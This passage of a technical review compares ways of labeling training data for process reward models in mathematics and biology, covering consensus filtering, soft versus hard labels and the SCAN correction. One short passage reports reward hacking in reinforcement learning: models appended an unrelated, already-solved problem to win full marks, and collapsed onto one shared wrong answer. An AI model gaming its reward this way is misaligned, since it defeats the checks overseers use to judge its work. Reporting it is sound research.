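Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, tried to make the judge better at catching such flaws. They took 7,500 training problems from MATH and had a 7B Qwen model write the solutions. The completer, a 7B mathematics model, wrote 32 to 128 rollouts per step, and wrote the most for problems it rarely solved. The team turned these rollouts into labels with a relative-progress rule, which the next section explains. The judge, QwQ-32B, analyzed each step in writing, wrote Python code to test it, read the output and identified the first error. If the judge and the rollouts disagreed about even one step, the team discarded the whole solution. This removed about 51% of the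 data and left 23,000 examples.

Running code adds evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's arithmetic. In one case from the finished PRM, a solution replaced cos 86° with sin 2° instead of sin 4°. The PRM's written analysis treated the substitution as correct. The code then printed that the two values were not equal, and the PRM generated text questioning its verdict. But the model also writes the code, so if it misinterprets the problem, the code can contain the same error. Some flaws, such as an unjustified assumption, also involve no calculation that code could check.

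Zhao and colleagues didn't check the agreed labels against human ones or train a PRM without the filter, so the size of the shared error and the benefit of filtering are unknown. Their 7B PRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on the same 23,000 filtered examples to answer yes or no directly, without reasoning or code, scored 60.0, so about 15 points came from letting the PRM reason before it scored each step. Even 60.0 is well above the roughly 46 that Qwen's smaller experiment reached with fifteen times as many filtered solutions. The stronger judge may explain this, but the two PRMs also started from different models.

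Losing the hardest training problems evidently didn't stop the PRM in *GenPRM* from finding errors in harder problems, though it might have done better with them. The team sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and dropped any problem whose solutions were all right or all wrong, which removed the hardest problems before filtering. The PRM trained only on MATH but still scored 72.2 on OlympiadBench and 69.8 on Omni-MATH.

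### One model asked many times

Repeated checks by a single model are more likely to share errors than checks from any other pairing. Sampling removes mistakes that the model makes only some of the time, but if it has learned a theorem incorrectly, it will probably make the same mistake on every run.

*ScalePRM* took majority votes from 16 runs of Qwen3-32B and kept one written check that matched the vote at every step. This is closer to voting than to filtering, because disagreement rarely removed a solution. About 63,000 of the 64,000 were kept.

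Each comparison uses the same verifier with and without voting, so a stronger judge can't explain the improvements. Voting raised the PRM's ProcessBench score from 63.9 to 67.5. For a version that writes out its reasons before each verdict, the score rose from 59.8 to 65.7. With a smaller verifier of 14 billion parameters, the same size as the PRM, the score rose from 61.8 to 65.1.

The researchers' own annotations matched 76% of the single-check labels and 89% of the voted ones, which allows a rough estimate of the shared error. If the 16 runs made independent errors and each was right 76% of the time on every step, a majority vote would be right about 99% of the time. In fact, 11% of the voted labels disagreed with the annotations, compared with the expected 1%. Voting removed a little over half of the disagreements, and most of the rest are probably mistakes that the model makes repeatedly,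 though some may be errors in the human annotations.

Varying the prompt or the model should reduce this problem. In *AURORA*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) combined judgments from several prompts and models, then cross-checked them against reference answers. Zhao and colleagues list the resulting PRM, Universal-PRM-7B, at 74.3 on ProcessBench, slightly above Qwen's 7B model, but the score alone doesn't show how much the voting contributed. Different prompts can direct a model's attention to different things but can't supply knowledge it lacks, so varying the model probably matters more.

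A reference answer gives a labeler outside information, but it can also introduce new errors that both labelers share. *ScalePRM* found that giving the verifier the answer helped less than voting did. The paper attributes this to the verifier anchoring on the outcome, so that it accepts flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejects sound steps when the final answer is wrong. Rollouts have the same bias, so pairing them with a judge that knows the answer could make the two labelers less independent.

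### Voted labels in reinforcement learning

*ScalePRM* also used its PRMs to train a language model. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write solutions in a fixed format, then ran reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems. The reward was the PRM's final verdict on each solution. The baseline rewarded solutions whose final answer matched the known one.

The model averaged 34.5% on six mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 43.9% with rewards from known answers and 47.4% with rewards from the PRM that writes out its reasons. Some of these benchmarks are tiny, and the model trained with PRM rewards led by only one problem on each of the two sets of AIME competition problems. But it also led with 16 attempts per problem, averaging 45.2% compared with 41.4% for the model trained with rewards from known answers.

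This is a strong result for a PRM whose labels required no known answers. It doesn't show that voting was responsible, because the researchers didn't run reinforcement learning with a PRM trained on single checks. The PRM that gives verdicts without reasons had the higher F1 on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7) but produced a weaker model (44.1% against 47.4%).

In another run, training rewarded agreement directly. The researchers sampled 16 solutions to each problem, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded solutions that matched it. For about 150 training steps, this worked as well as training with known answers. Then performance collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The 16 labelers were in effect copies of the model being trained, and the reward made them more likely to share errors. A PRM trained beforehand on voted labels avoids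 this particular failure because its labels are fixed.

The PRM can still be exploited in other ways. Without strict rules on solution format, models learned to append an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the PRM then gave full marks to solutions that failed the actual task.

### Several labelers and similar steps, in biology

In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) extended consensus to a field where expert step labels are scarce. Each question is whether suppressing one gene in a given cell type changes another gene's activity, and in which direction. A language model generated 351,000 chains of reasoning containing more than 4 million steps.

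Six labelers marked each step. Three were the same judge, Qwen3-32B, given either facts from a biological database, the same facts plus worked examples, or nothing extra. The other three used rollouts from Qwen3 models of different sizes and marked a step correct if at least half of its rollouts reached the known answer. The majority label became the training label.

The team then measured two kinds of agreement. Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the six labels, so it is 1 when all six agree and 0.75 when they split evenly. Neighborhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps in the data, with similarity based on the text and, in some versions, the genes involved. The neighbors don't need to have the same label as the step itself, so a step marked correct can count as reliable even if all 20 neighbors are unanimously marked incorrect.

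These two measures divide the steps into four groups. The table shows results on a cell type absent from the PRM's training data. F1 here measures whether Best-of-8 chooses the right final answers, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench F1.

| Steps used for training | F1 alone | F1 with the doubly agreed steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly agreed: labelers agree, and agree on similar steps | 63.4 | n/a |
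| Labelers agree, but not on similar steps | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| Labelers disagree, but agree on similar steps | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| Labelers disagree on the step and on similar steps | 52.4 | 64.2 |

A PRM trained on only the doubly agreed steps, about 62% of the labels, scores almost as well as one trained on the full set, which reached 64.0. As in Qwen's smaller experiment, filtering reduced the training data without improving the PRM. The other three groups score low partly because they are small, with only 38% of the labels between them.

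Adding any of the rejected groups to the agreed steps raised the score by about a point, even the group with no agreement, so disputed labels can evidently still be useful. The team's most efficient training set also supports this. They chose its 100,000 chains to represent the four groups as evenly as possible, which gave disputed steps more weight than in the full data. Training on this set scored about 64.5, slightly better than training on all 351,000 chains.

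On a separate task about disease-related gene variants, the ranking reversed in one setup. A PRM trained only on the steps with the least agreement chose the right answer 85.2% of the time, while one trained only on the doubly agreed steps did so 79.0% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test of 290 questions, so the gap would be about 18 questions. With a different method of finding similar steps, the PRM trained on the doubly agreed steps did better.

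Shared error is a serious concern here because all six labelers used the true final answer. Every judge prompt included that answer and instructions to consider whether each step moved toward it, and rollouts counted as successful if they reached it. If a chain of reasoning invents a biological pathway and happens to reach the right answer, both methods may approve the invented step because it led there. The paper says it aims to catch this kind of error. The three rollout models, the judge, and the model that wrote the reasoning also belong to the same family.

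Replacing the 32B judge with a 4B one left the average F1 across four cell types essentially unchanged, at 68.6 compared with 68.5, which also fits this worry. Chan and colleagues conclude that their method tolerates weak labelers. The result could also mean that most of the useful information came from the known answer, which both judges saw.

The team had no expert step labels, so they could not measure how often the agreed labels were right. Their theoretical guarantee doesn't establish this either, because it assumes that each label's reliability score equals its true probability of being correct. The guarantee adds a penalty when the scores are off. Shared errors violate the assumption, because the labelers agree confidently on a wrong label.

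### Testing a pair before labeling

In mathematics, a team can measure shared error before it labels any training data, because PRM800K and ProcessBench already contain human labels. It can run both labelers on a sample, count the steps or solutions on which both are wrong, and compare the precision of the agreed labels with the accuracy of the better labeler. About 200 agreed labels drawn from different solutions would usually be enough to distinguish a precision of 88% from 80%.

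The test should report results on hard problems separately, since a good average can hide poor labels there. It should do the same for flawed solutions with correct final answers, where rollouts and judges are most likely to fail together. In fields without human step labels, such as the gene questions above, experts would have to check a few hundred steps on which the labelers agree, because agreement among machines can't replace that check. This is far less work than labeling a training set.

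## Should the training target be a yes-or-no label or a proportion?

A step with three successes in eight rollouts can get a hard label of 1 or a soft label of 0.375, and results are mixed on which trains the better PRM. Soft labels did clearly better in two studies, while hard labels did better in two others, mostly by small margins, with a large lead only on data that a judge had already filtered. Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in what the PRM's score is used for. Soft labels train a PRM to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, whereas hard labels can train it to recognize whether a step is correct, but only once most of the label errors have been removed.

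### The two losses

A loss measures how far the PRM's score r for a step is from the label y, and training adjusts the PRM to reduce it. The two common choices are

cross-entropy = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

squared error = (y − r)².

Cross-entropy and squared error both accept any label from 0 to 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives one cross-entropy formula for both hard and soft labels. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones, as did Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) in *SCOPE*.

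Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to step 3 of the first ticket solution, which wrongly computes 50 − 10 = 30. The cross-entropy is only 0.11 with the hard label of 1, but 1.48 with the soft label of 0.375. Training on the hard label raises the score further, while training on the soft label lowers it.

If the PRM can't distinguish between many steps, cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest when its score for them equals their average label. The two losses differ in how strongly they correct a mistake. For a score r produced by the usual logistic function and a label y, the correction from one example is proportional to r − y under cross-entropy and to 2(r − y)r(1 − r) under squared error. When the score is 0.99 and the label is 0, these are 0.99 and about 0.02. Squared error therefore barely corrects a confident mistake, though a wrong label also does less damage to a confident correct score.

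*From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which trains on soft labels with cross-entropy, argues that estimates near 0.5 have weaker gradients and so regularize training. The gradients are weak only when the PRM's own score is also near 0.5. If the PRM scores a sound step at 0.95, a label of 0.5 pushes the score down, with a gradient of 0.45 with respect to the logit. A completer can also fail half the time after a correct step, so a soft label of 0.5 doesn't show that the step itself is in doubt.

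Labels of 0 and 1 can have the same average effect as soft labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), a study of examples on which annotators disagree, compares soft-label training with drawing a fresh 0 or 1 for each example in every pass through the data, using the soft label as the probability of a 1. The two methods optimize the same objective in expectation. Step 3 of the ticket solution would get a 1 in about three passes out of eight, whereas the usual hard label gives it a 1 every time because one success is enough. That rule therefore matters more than whether the labels are fractions.

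### Sampling error with eight rollouts

If the completer's true success rate from a step is p, the soft label from k rollouts is right on average and has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/k). *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models rollout scores this way. The hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With eight rollouts:

| True success rate | Standard error of the soft label | Chance that the hard label is 1 |
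|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | over 99% |

A single soft label is a crude measurement of a step's true rate. A step with a true rate of 0.5 often gets a label as low as 0.375 or as high as 0.625. At a true rate of 0.1, the soft label and the yes-or-no label are both 0 in 43% of cases.

Over a large training set, the errors in soft labels mostly cancel, so the PRM learns to predict approximately the values in the first column. A PRM trained on hard labels learns to predict the values in the last column, which are nearly the same for success rates of 0.3 and 0.9. Extra rollouts make the soft label more precise but the hard label less informative. With 32 rollouts, a step with a true success rate of 0.1 gets a hard label of 1 97% of the time.

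Hard labels also don't show how much evidence supports them. In the model of *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, a positive label is more likely to be wrong when fewer rollouts succeeded. A step with one successful rollout out of eight gets the same label of 1 as a step with eight out of eight, although one success is much weaker evidence that the step is sound.

### What wrong hard labels teach

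Let q be the true chance that a step is correct, given everything the PRM can see. Suppose the labeler marks flawed steps correct at rate a and sound steps incorrect at rate b. A step gets a 1 if it is sound and the labeler accepts it, with probability q(1 − b), or if it is flawed and the labeler accepts it anyway, with probability (1 − q)a. A PRM that fits its labels perfectly learns the sum:

learned score = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a = a + (1 − a − b)q.

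With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, a step that is certainly flawed scores 0.6 and one that is certainly sound scores 0.9. Both scores are above a threshold of 0.5, so the PRM never flags an error.

The scores keep their order as long as a + b is below 1. A PRM with these flaws can therefore still choose well among solutions to one problem, which is one reason to train it to rank steps by Q-value. Moving the threshold to 0.75, halfway between 0.6 and 0.9, would also fix the example. But a and b depend on the problem. On a problem that is hard for the completer, a might be 0.1 and b 0.4. Scores would then range from 0.1 to 0.6, and a threshold of 0.75 would reject every step.

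The same reasoning applies to soft labels. If the completer succeeds at rate s from sound steps and at rate f from flawed ones, the PRM learns f + (s − f)q. The comparison below of soft and hard labels uses invented success rates, with eight rollouts for each hard label.

| Situation | Soft: flawed step | Soft: sound step | Hard: flawed step | Hard: sound step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, strong completer (f = 0.3, s = 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
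| Hard problem, weak completer (f = 0.01, s = 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

Neither soft nor hard labels are better in general, even for the same completer. At a threshold of 0.5, soft labels separate the steps correctly on the easy problem, while hard labels accept every step. On the hard problem, soft labels reject every step, while hard labels separate them correctly.

### Experiments that favored soft labels

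In 2024, Luo and colleagues compared hard (yes-or-no) labels with soft (proportion) labels, using eight rollouts per estimate on MATH problems and cross-entropy for both kinds of label. The PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for the one trained on hard labels and 64.2% for a third trained on preferences between alternative next steps. The team used soft labels for its main results, although it argued for hard ones.

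The test set came from MATH test problems, and the paper describes it as small. Its account of the comparison doesn't give the number of steps or the source of their labels. If the labels came from rollouts, the test partly measured how well each PRM predicts rollouts, which would favor soft labels.

*MM-PRM* (2025) found a larger gap between soft and hard labels on school mathematics problems with images. It generated about 747,000 step labels from 10,000 problems, trained PRMs on soft and hard versions of the labels, and used the PRMs to choose the best of 16 solutions to each of 500 test problems. It tried six ways of combining step scores into a score for the whole solution.

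| Rule for combining step scores | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest step | 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Average | 43.0 | 34.4 |
| Highest step | 43.4 | 35.6 |
| Sum of log-probabilities (equivalent to the product) | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Sum of log-odds | 43.2 | 33.8 |
| Mean odds | 42.8 | 37.0 |

Without a PRM, the model that wrote the solutions averaged 33.9%, so under the average rule, the PRM trained on hard labels was barely better than choosing a solution at random.

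This may be because half of the 10,000 problems were multiple choice. With four options, a completer that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of eight guesses is right 90% of the time. A badly flawed step would then usually get a hard label of 1 but a soft label near 0.25.

Soft labels had their best result with the highest-step rule, which is a strange way to check reasoning because a solution with one very convincing step can win despite an obvious error in another. The rule makes more sense if the scores are forecasts of whether the final answer will be correct. The result is good evidence that soft labels help a PRM choose answers, but it provides little evidence about whether they help it locate errors.

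### Experiments that favored hard labels

In the early trial by Zhang and colleagues on unfiltered solutions, the PRMs trained on soft and hard labels both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench and were within about half a point of each other on all four parts. On Best-of-8, hard labels led soft labels by 65.5% to 64.4%, but majority voting beat both at 66.2%. The gap between hard and soft labels came mostly from the harder sets. They tied at 96.8% on GSM8K, while hard labels led by 43.7% to 41.0% on OlympiadBench.

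The team then trained both kinds of PRM on 3 million examples and on the 1.5 million that remained after consensus filtering. The two kinds differed little before filtering, but hard labels were substantially better on both tests after it.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for using yes-or-no labels. First, a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction that the PRM should learn. Second, eight rollouts give a high-variance estimate of a step's success rate. The first reason is stronger, because the random error in these estimates largely cancels over a million examples, but the error from a correct step's low success rate on a difficult problem does not.

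Xu and colleagues found a smaller advantage for hard labels, 64.9% against 64.6% on Best-of-8 and 54.4 against 52.8 on ProcessBench. They sampled 64 solutions per problem rather than running separate rollouts, had a language model translate each step into code, and merged solutions that began with equivalent code into a tree. A step's soft label is the share of solutions passing through it that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one of them does.

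This design gives the soft and hard labels little chance to differ. The finished tree had 65.5 nodes for every 100 original steps, so each node covered about 1.5 steps on average. When only one solution passes through a node, the two labels are identical. The 0.3-point gap on Best-of-8 is also too small to mean much.

### How many successes should a hard label require?

A hard label can require more than one success. Zhang and colleagues tested thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on the 3 million examples. Both Best-of-8 and ProcessBench scores fell as the threshold rose, so the usual rule of requiring one success worked best.

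A higher threshold reduces over-estimation but increases under-estimation. Suppose the completer succeeds 10% of the time from flawed steps and 30% from sound ones.

| Successes required | Flawed steps marked correct | Sound steps marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 57% | 6% |
| 2 of 8 | 19% | 26% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5% | 81% |

In this example, requiring two successes separates the steps best. Qwen's results suggest that its completers recovered from flaws less often than in the example, or that wrongly rejecting a sound step did more damage than accepting a flawed one. The second explanation is plausible because the team deleted every step after the first 0. A mistaken 0 at step 2 of a correct ten-step solution mislabels that step and also removes eight good ones from the training data.

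### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once. A positive number in the last column means that soft labels did better.

| Study | Loss for soft labels | Test | Soft minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | cross-entropy | step accuracy | +6.8 |
| *MM-PRM* | cross-entropy | Best-of-16, average rule | +8.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | squared error | Best-of-8 | −0.3 |
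| Xu and colleagues | squared error | ProcessBench | −1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, unfiltered | squared error | Best-of-8 | −1.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, unfiltered | squared error | ProcessBench | 0.0 |

**Filtering** is the best-supported explanation for why hard labels did so much better in Qwen's later test, because the team varied it within one study. Every hard label that survives the filter matches the judge's verdict, so a and b both fall. The filter doesn't check the proportions, however. If three of eight rollouts succeed from a sound step, the judge confirms that the step is correct, but its soft label stays at 0.375. After filtering, the test is therefore close to a comparison of judge labels with rollout estimates on the same solutions.

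Fractions may work better when they measure doubt about whether a step is correct. Tan and colleagues labeled steps with several judge prompts and found that averaging the verdicts was more accurate than taking the majority vote. A value of 0.6 from the judges means that they disagree about the step, while 0.6 from rollouts may only mean that the problem is hard.

The comparison also depends on how step scores are combined at test time. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on rollouts choose answers better when only the last step's score counts, while PRMs trained on judge or human labels do better with the product or minimum of the step scores. Suppose a PRM trained on soft labels scores the steps of a correct four-step solution 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and those of a wrong two-step solution 0.5 and 0.5. The products are 0.23 and 0.25, so the wrong solution wins. With the last scores,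 0.95 and 0.5, the correct solution wins. Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both compared label types on Best-of-8 using the product, which probably lowered the accuracy of soft labels somewhat on harder problems.

The earlier calculation suggests that the completer's strength relative to the problems should matter a great deal, but the four studies don't consistently show this. Xu and colleagues kept only problems that their model solved more than 75% of the time. Soft labels should have done better there, but they did slightly worse. That study is a weak test, though, because its labels were nearly identical.

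Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions probably explain the size of the gap in *MM-PRM*, because they corrupt hard labels more than soft ones. The use of images alone is a less convincing explanation.

Soft labels won in every study that trained on them with cross-entropy and in none that used squared error. This could be a coincidence, because none of the four studies trained on soft labels with both losses. Qwen's tie on unfiltered data also suggests that squared error isn't a serious handicap by itself. A useful experiment would train on both kinds of label with both losses, before and after filtering, and report ProcessBench alongside Best-of-N under the product and last-step rules.

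For now, soft labels are the better choice for a PRM used to choose answers and trained only on rollouts, especially when correct answers are easy to guess. Hard labels are better for locating errors if a judge has checked them. *SCAN* mixes the two kinds of target.

### Comparing success rates before and after a step

Both kinds of label treat a low success rate the same way whether the step caused it or the problem was hard from the start. In *GenPRM*, Zhao and colleagues use a target that separates the two:

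relative progress = success rate after the step / success rate before it.

They label a step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. On the first ticket solution, with an invented success rate of 0.9 before any step, the rule gives:

| Step | Before | After | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0 |

The rule correctly places the error at step 3, while the usual hard label places it at step 4. On a difficult problem, a sound step might lower the success rate from 0.10 to 0.09. Its soft label would be only 0.09, but its ratio is 0.9, so the step passes.

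A ratio of two estimates is noisier than either one. If a step leaves the success rate unchanged at 0.5, estimating the rate from eight rollouts before the step and eight after gives a ratio below 0.8 31% of the time. With 64 rollouts each, which Zhao and colleagues used for problems of medium difficulty, this falls to about 11%. They used 128 for the hardest problems, but at a success rate of 0.05, roughly a third of such steps would still have a ratio below 0.8. The errors are also linked, because overestimating the success rate after one step lowers the next step's ratio.

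Zhao and colleagues compared several rules by the ProcessBench score of the finished PRM. The usual hard label gave 73.2, and the ratio with a threshold of 0.8 gave 75.2. A threshold of 1.0 gave only 72.3, as one would expect if chance pushes the ratio slightly below 1 for many sound steps. Subtracting the two success rates instead of dividing them gave 74.1 to 74.3, depending on the threshold.

Most of the two-point gain came from the easiest problems. GSM8K rose from 72.9 to 78.7, while OlympiadBench fell from 73.2 to 72.2. This fits the idea that completers often recover from errors on easy problems, where the ratio can show a drop that the hard label does not.

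However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better labels. Because the team kept only solutions whose labels matched the judge's, changing the rule affected which solutions it kept, but not their labels. The team also compared thresholds on the same benchmark it used for the final result, so some of the advantage of 0.8 may be luck.

### Representing uncertainty in the score

A PRM can also keep the soft label and estimate how reliable its own prediction is. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. First, the PRM may predict the completer's success rate badly, especially on unfamiliar problems. Second, even a perfect prediction will be too high if the model that later writes the solutions is weaker than the completer that produced the labels.

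Their PRM has several small output layers, called reward heads, on one shared language model. Each head predicts a success rate. The team trained the heads with cross-entropy on soft labels from 80% of the data, then trained a second network on the remaining 20% to weight the heads for each partial solution.

A head gets more weight when its prediction makes the observed rollouts more likely. Suppose three heads predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and six of eight rollouts succeed. Under the binomial formula, the heads' predictions give that result probabilities of 0.149, 0.209 and 0.010. If the heads start with equal weights, their new weights are 0.40, 0.57 and 0.03, and the weighted score is 0.71. No rollouts are available when the PRM scores a new solution, so the second network has to predict the weights.

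The final stage multiplies each weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the head's prediction and β controls the strength of the adjustment. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This shifts weight toward lower predictions. With β = 0.5, the score in the example falls from 0.71 to 0.66. If all the heads had predicted 0.71, the score would not have changed, because the adjustment lowers it only when the heads disagree.

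On four sets of problems with images, the method had an average Brier score, a measure of squared prediction error, of 0.173, compared with 0.209 for a standard PRM. Average Best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for majority voting. Removing either the learned weights or the shift toward lower scores reduced accuracy on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, from 35.9% to 35.1%. Those differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

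Better calibration doesn't always improve answer selection. BetaPRM, a competing method that predicts a distribution of success rates, had a worse average Brier score than the standard PRM (0.225) but higher Best-of-16 accuracy (55.7%).

Qiao and colleagues measured calibration against rollout success rates, so their method doesn't address over-estimation. If a completer repairs a flawed step in all eight rollouts, every head can learn to give that step a high score. Because the heads then agree, the adjustment barely changes the score.

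## Can rollout labels be corrected without a stronger judge?

A completer's success rates can be used to correct some errors in its rollout labels. SCAN, which Ding and colleagues introduced in September 2025, avoids problems that the completer often fails and softens the labels just before the detected error. PRMs trained this way scored up to 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels and 73.5 for Qwen's released 7B PRM, whose labels a 72B judge had checked. The correction added about 8 points in the best-controlled comparison, but only 1 to 4 in an independent re-run on other data. SCAN also can't detect a flawed step in a solution that ends with the right answer.

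### Where rollouts misplace the first error

Ding and colleagues first measured the noise in rollout labels by running four completers (the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) on the 3,400 expert-labeled solutions in ProcessBench. Each completer wrote eight rollouts per step. It also attempted every problem 16 times from the beginning, and they call its share of correct answers its self-confidence on that problem. Calculating self-confidence therefore requires a known answer.

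When the rollouts placed the first error too early, it was usually on a problem with low self-confidence. Chance alone would produce this pattern. If rollouts from a correct step succeed 25% of the time, all eight will fail 10% of the time, but at a success rate of 75%, all eight will fail only about once in 65,000 times.

Exact locations were most common on problems with high self-confidence. Late locations occurred mostly on high-confidence problems when the completer was the 7B Qwen model, but were more evenly spread when it was Llama-3.1-8B.

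Two further findings shaped the method. When rollouts detected no error, they were much less likely to have missed one if self-confidence was high. When they detected an error on a high-confidence problem but misplaced it, the location they gave was usually shortly after the true one, and the number of cases fell as the distance grew.

### How SCAN selects solutions and sets the targets

1. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a model writes 64 or 128 solutions. The share with the right answer is its self-confidence.
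2. On high-confidence problems, solutions with the right answer enter the training set as fully correct, without any rollouts. Checking a ten-step solution would have taken 80.
3. Solutions with a wrong answer get eight rollouts per step if self-confidence is above a set level. The same model writes these rollouts, starting from the first step and stopping at the first step where none succeeds. That step is the detected error.
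4. The rollout estimates become training targets, and a 7B PRM trains on them with cross-entropy for one pass through the data.

Every solution that receives rollouts ends up in the training set, whereas Qwen's consensus filter discarded at least half of its solutions after they had been labeled.

The target for a step depends on its distance from the detected error. For the error itself and the two steps before it,

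target = min(rollout estimate / self-confidence, 1).

Earlier steps keep their hard label of 1. Ding and colleagues call the two-step limit the tolerance distance. In this invented example, self-confidence is 0.75.

| Step | Successful rollouts | Rollout estimate | Steps before the detected error | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 2 | 0.5 |
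| 4 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the true error is at step 4, a hard label would have trained the PRM to score that step as correct, while the target of 0.17 trains it to give the step a low score. If the true error is at step 5, the same target wrongly penalizes step 4. SCAN uses this target despite that risk because late detection is the more common mistake on high-confidence problems.

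With an assumed self-confidence of 0.9, the targets for the first four steps of the first ticket solution are 1, 0.83, 0.42 and 0. The flawed third step drops from a hard label of 1 to 0.42, and the correct second step stays well above 0.5.

### What dividing by self-confidence achieves

The division is meant to make labels from different completers comparable. Suppose a strong completer solves a problem 90% of the time and a weak one 45%. After a sound step that leaves their chances unchanged, their rollout estimates are 0.9 and 0.45, but both targets are 1. After a flawed step that cuts each completer's chance to a third of its previous value, both targets are 0.33.

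This works only if a weak completer's chance of success is lower by the same factor everywhere. A strong completer is often also better at repairing errors. If it recovers from the flawed step 30% of the time and the weak one only 2%, the targets are 0.33 and 0.04, so the labels still depend on which model wrote the rollouts. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* makes a related criticism, that SCAN denoises the rollouts of one fixed model. SCAN's larger dataset combines three completers, but each label comes from only one.

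Comparing a step with the problem's overall difficulty predates SCAN. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (March 2025) divided the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare question. The relative-progress rule of Zhao and colleagues divides by the rate after the previous step instead. In the table above, that ratio is 0.75 for step 2, below their cutoff of 0.8, so their rule would place the error there. But six successes out of eight equals this completer's success rate on the problem as a whole. SCAN's denominator is also more precise because it comes from at least 64 attempts rather than eight rollouts.

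The numerator is still noisy. A sound step with a true success rate of 0.75 will sometimes have only four or five successes, and the cap at 1 keeps lucky results from offsetting unlucky ones. Near a detected error, the average target for such a step is about 0.92.

### Errors that survive the correction

If a sound step leads to an unusually difficult calculation and all eight rollouts fail, SCAN places the error at that step, just as plain rollouts would, because dividing a success rate of zero by self-confidence still gives zero. SCAN's only protection is to avoid low-confidence problems, which doesn't help when one route through an otherwise easy problem is hard.

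A flawed step also keeps a target of 1 if it comes more than two steps before the detected error, even if only one rollout in eight succeeded. The noise model in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* supports softening labels near the detected error, where successes are usually becoming rare. But it suggests the number of successes would be a better guide than distance to which labels to soften.

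The third kind of error is a flawed solution that reaches the right answer. SCAN labels every step of such a solution correct without checking any of them. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and chose not to run rollouts on these solutions because it would have taken too much compute. Rollouts would catch few of these flaws anyway, so finding them requires a judge that reads the steps.

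### ProcessBench results

The 1.5B Qwen model generated all the solutions and rollouts in the first dataset, SCAN-Base, which has 101,000 examples. A 7B PRM trained on it scored 56.8 on ProcessBench. Adding 97,000 examples from the 7B Qwen model and Llama-3.2-3B produced SCAN-Pro and raised the score to 59.1. The comparison below is with a PRM trained on the 264,000 human-labeled examples from PRM800K.

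| Test set | SCAN-Pro: errors located | SCAN-Pro: correct solutions accepted | SCAN-Pro: F1 | Human labels: errors located | Human labels: correct solutions accepted | Human labels: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 53.1 | 95.3 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 58.6 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 48.0 | 90.1 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.2 | 47.8 | 45.9 | 35.7 | 87.3 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 37.8 | 53.1 | 44.2 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 44.3 |

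It is impressive that labels from a 1.5B model can train a PRM about as well as human labels, but SCAN-Pro's overall lead over the PRM trained on human labels depends on GSM8K. On the other three sets, SCAN-Pro averages 51.8 and the human-label PRM averages 52.5.

SCAN-Pro locates more errors on every set, partly because it is much stricter. On OlympiadBench, it accepts only 47.8% of the fully correct solutions. Doubling the data barely helped, since SCAN-Base had accepted 45.4%. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on 860,000 uncorrected rollout labels accepted 41.3%, so SCAN doesn't remove the main weakness of rollout labels on hard problems.

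SCAN's choice of positives may explain this. They all come from problems that the completer usually solves, so the training data includes few correct solutions that would be hard for the completer to generate, and the PRM may learn to treat unfamiliar difficulty as a sign of error. A lack of olympiad problems in the training data is a less likely cause and can't fully account for the result, because PRM800K also contains only MATH problems.

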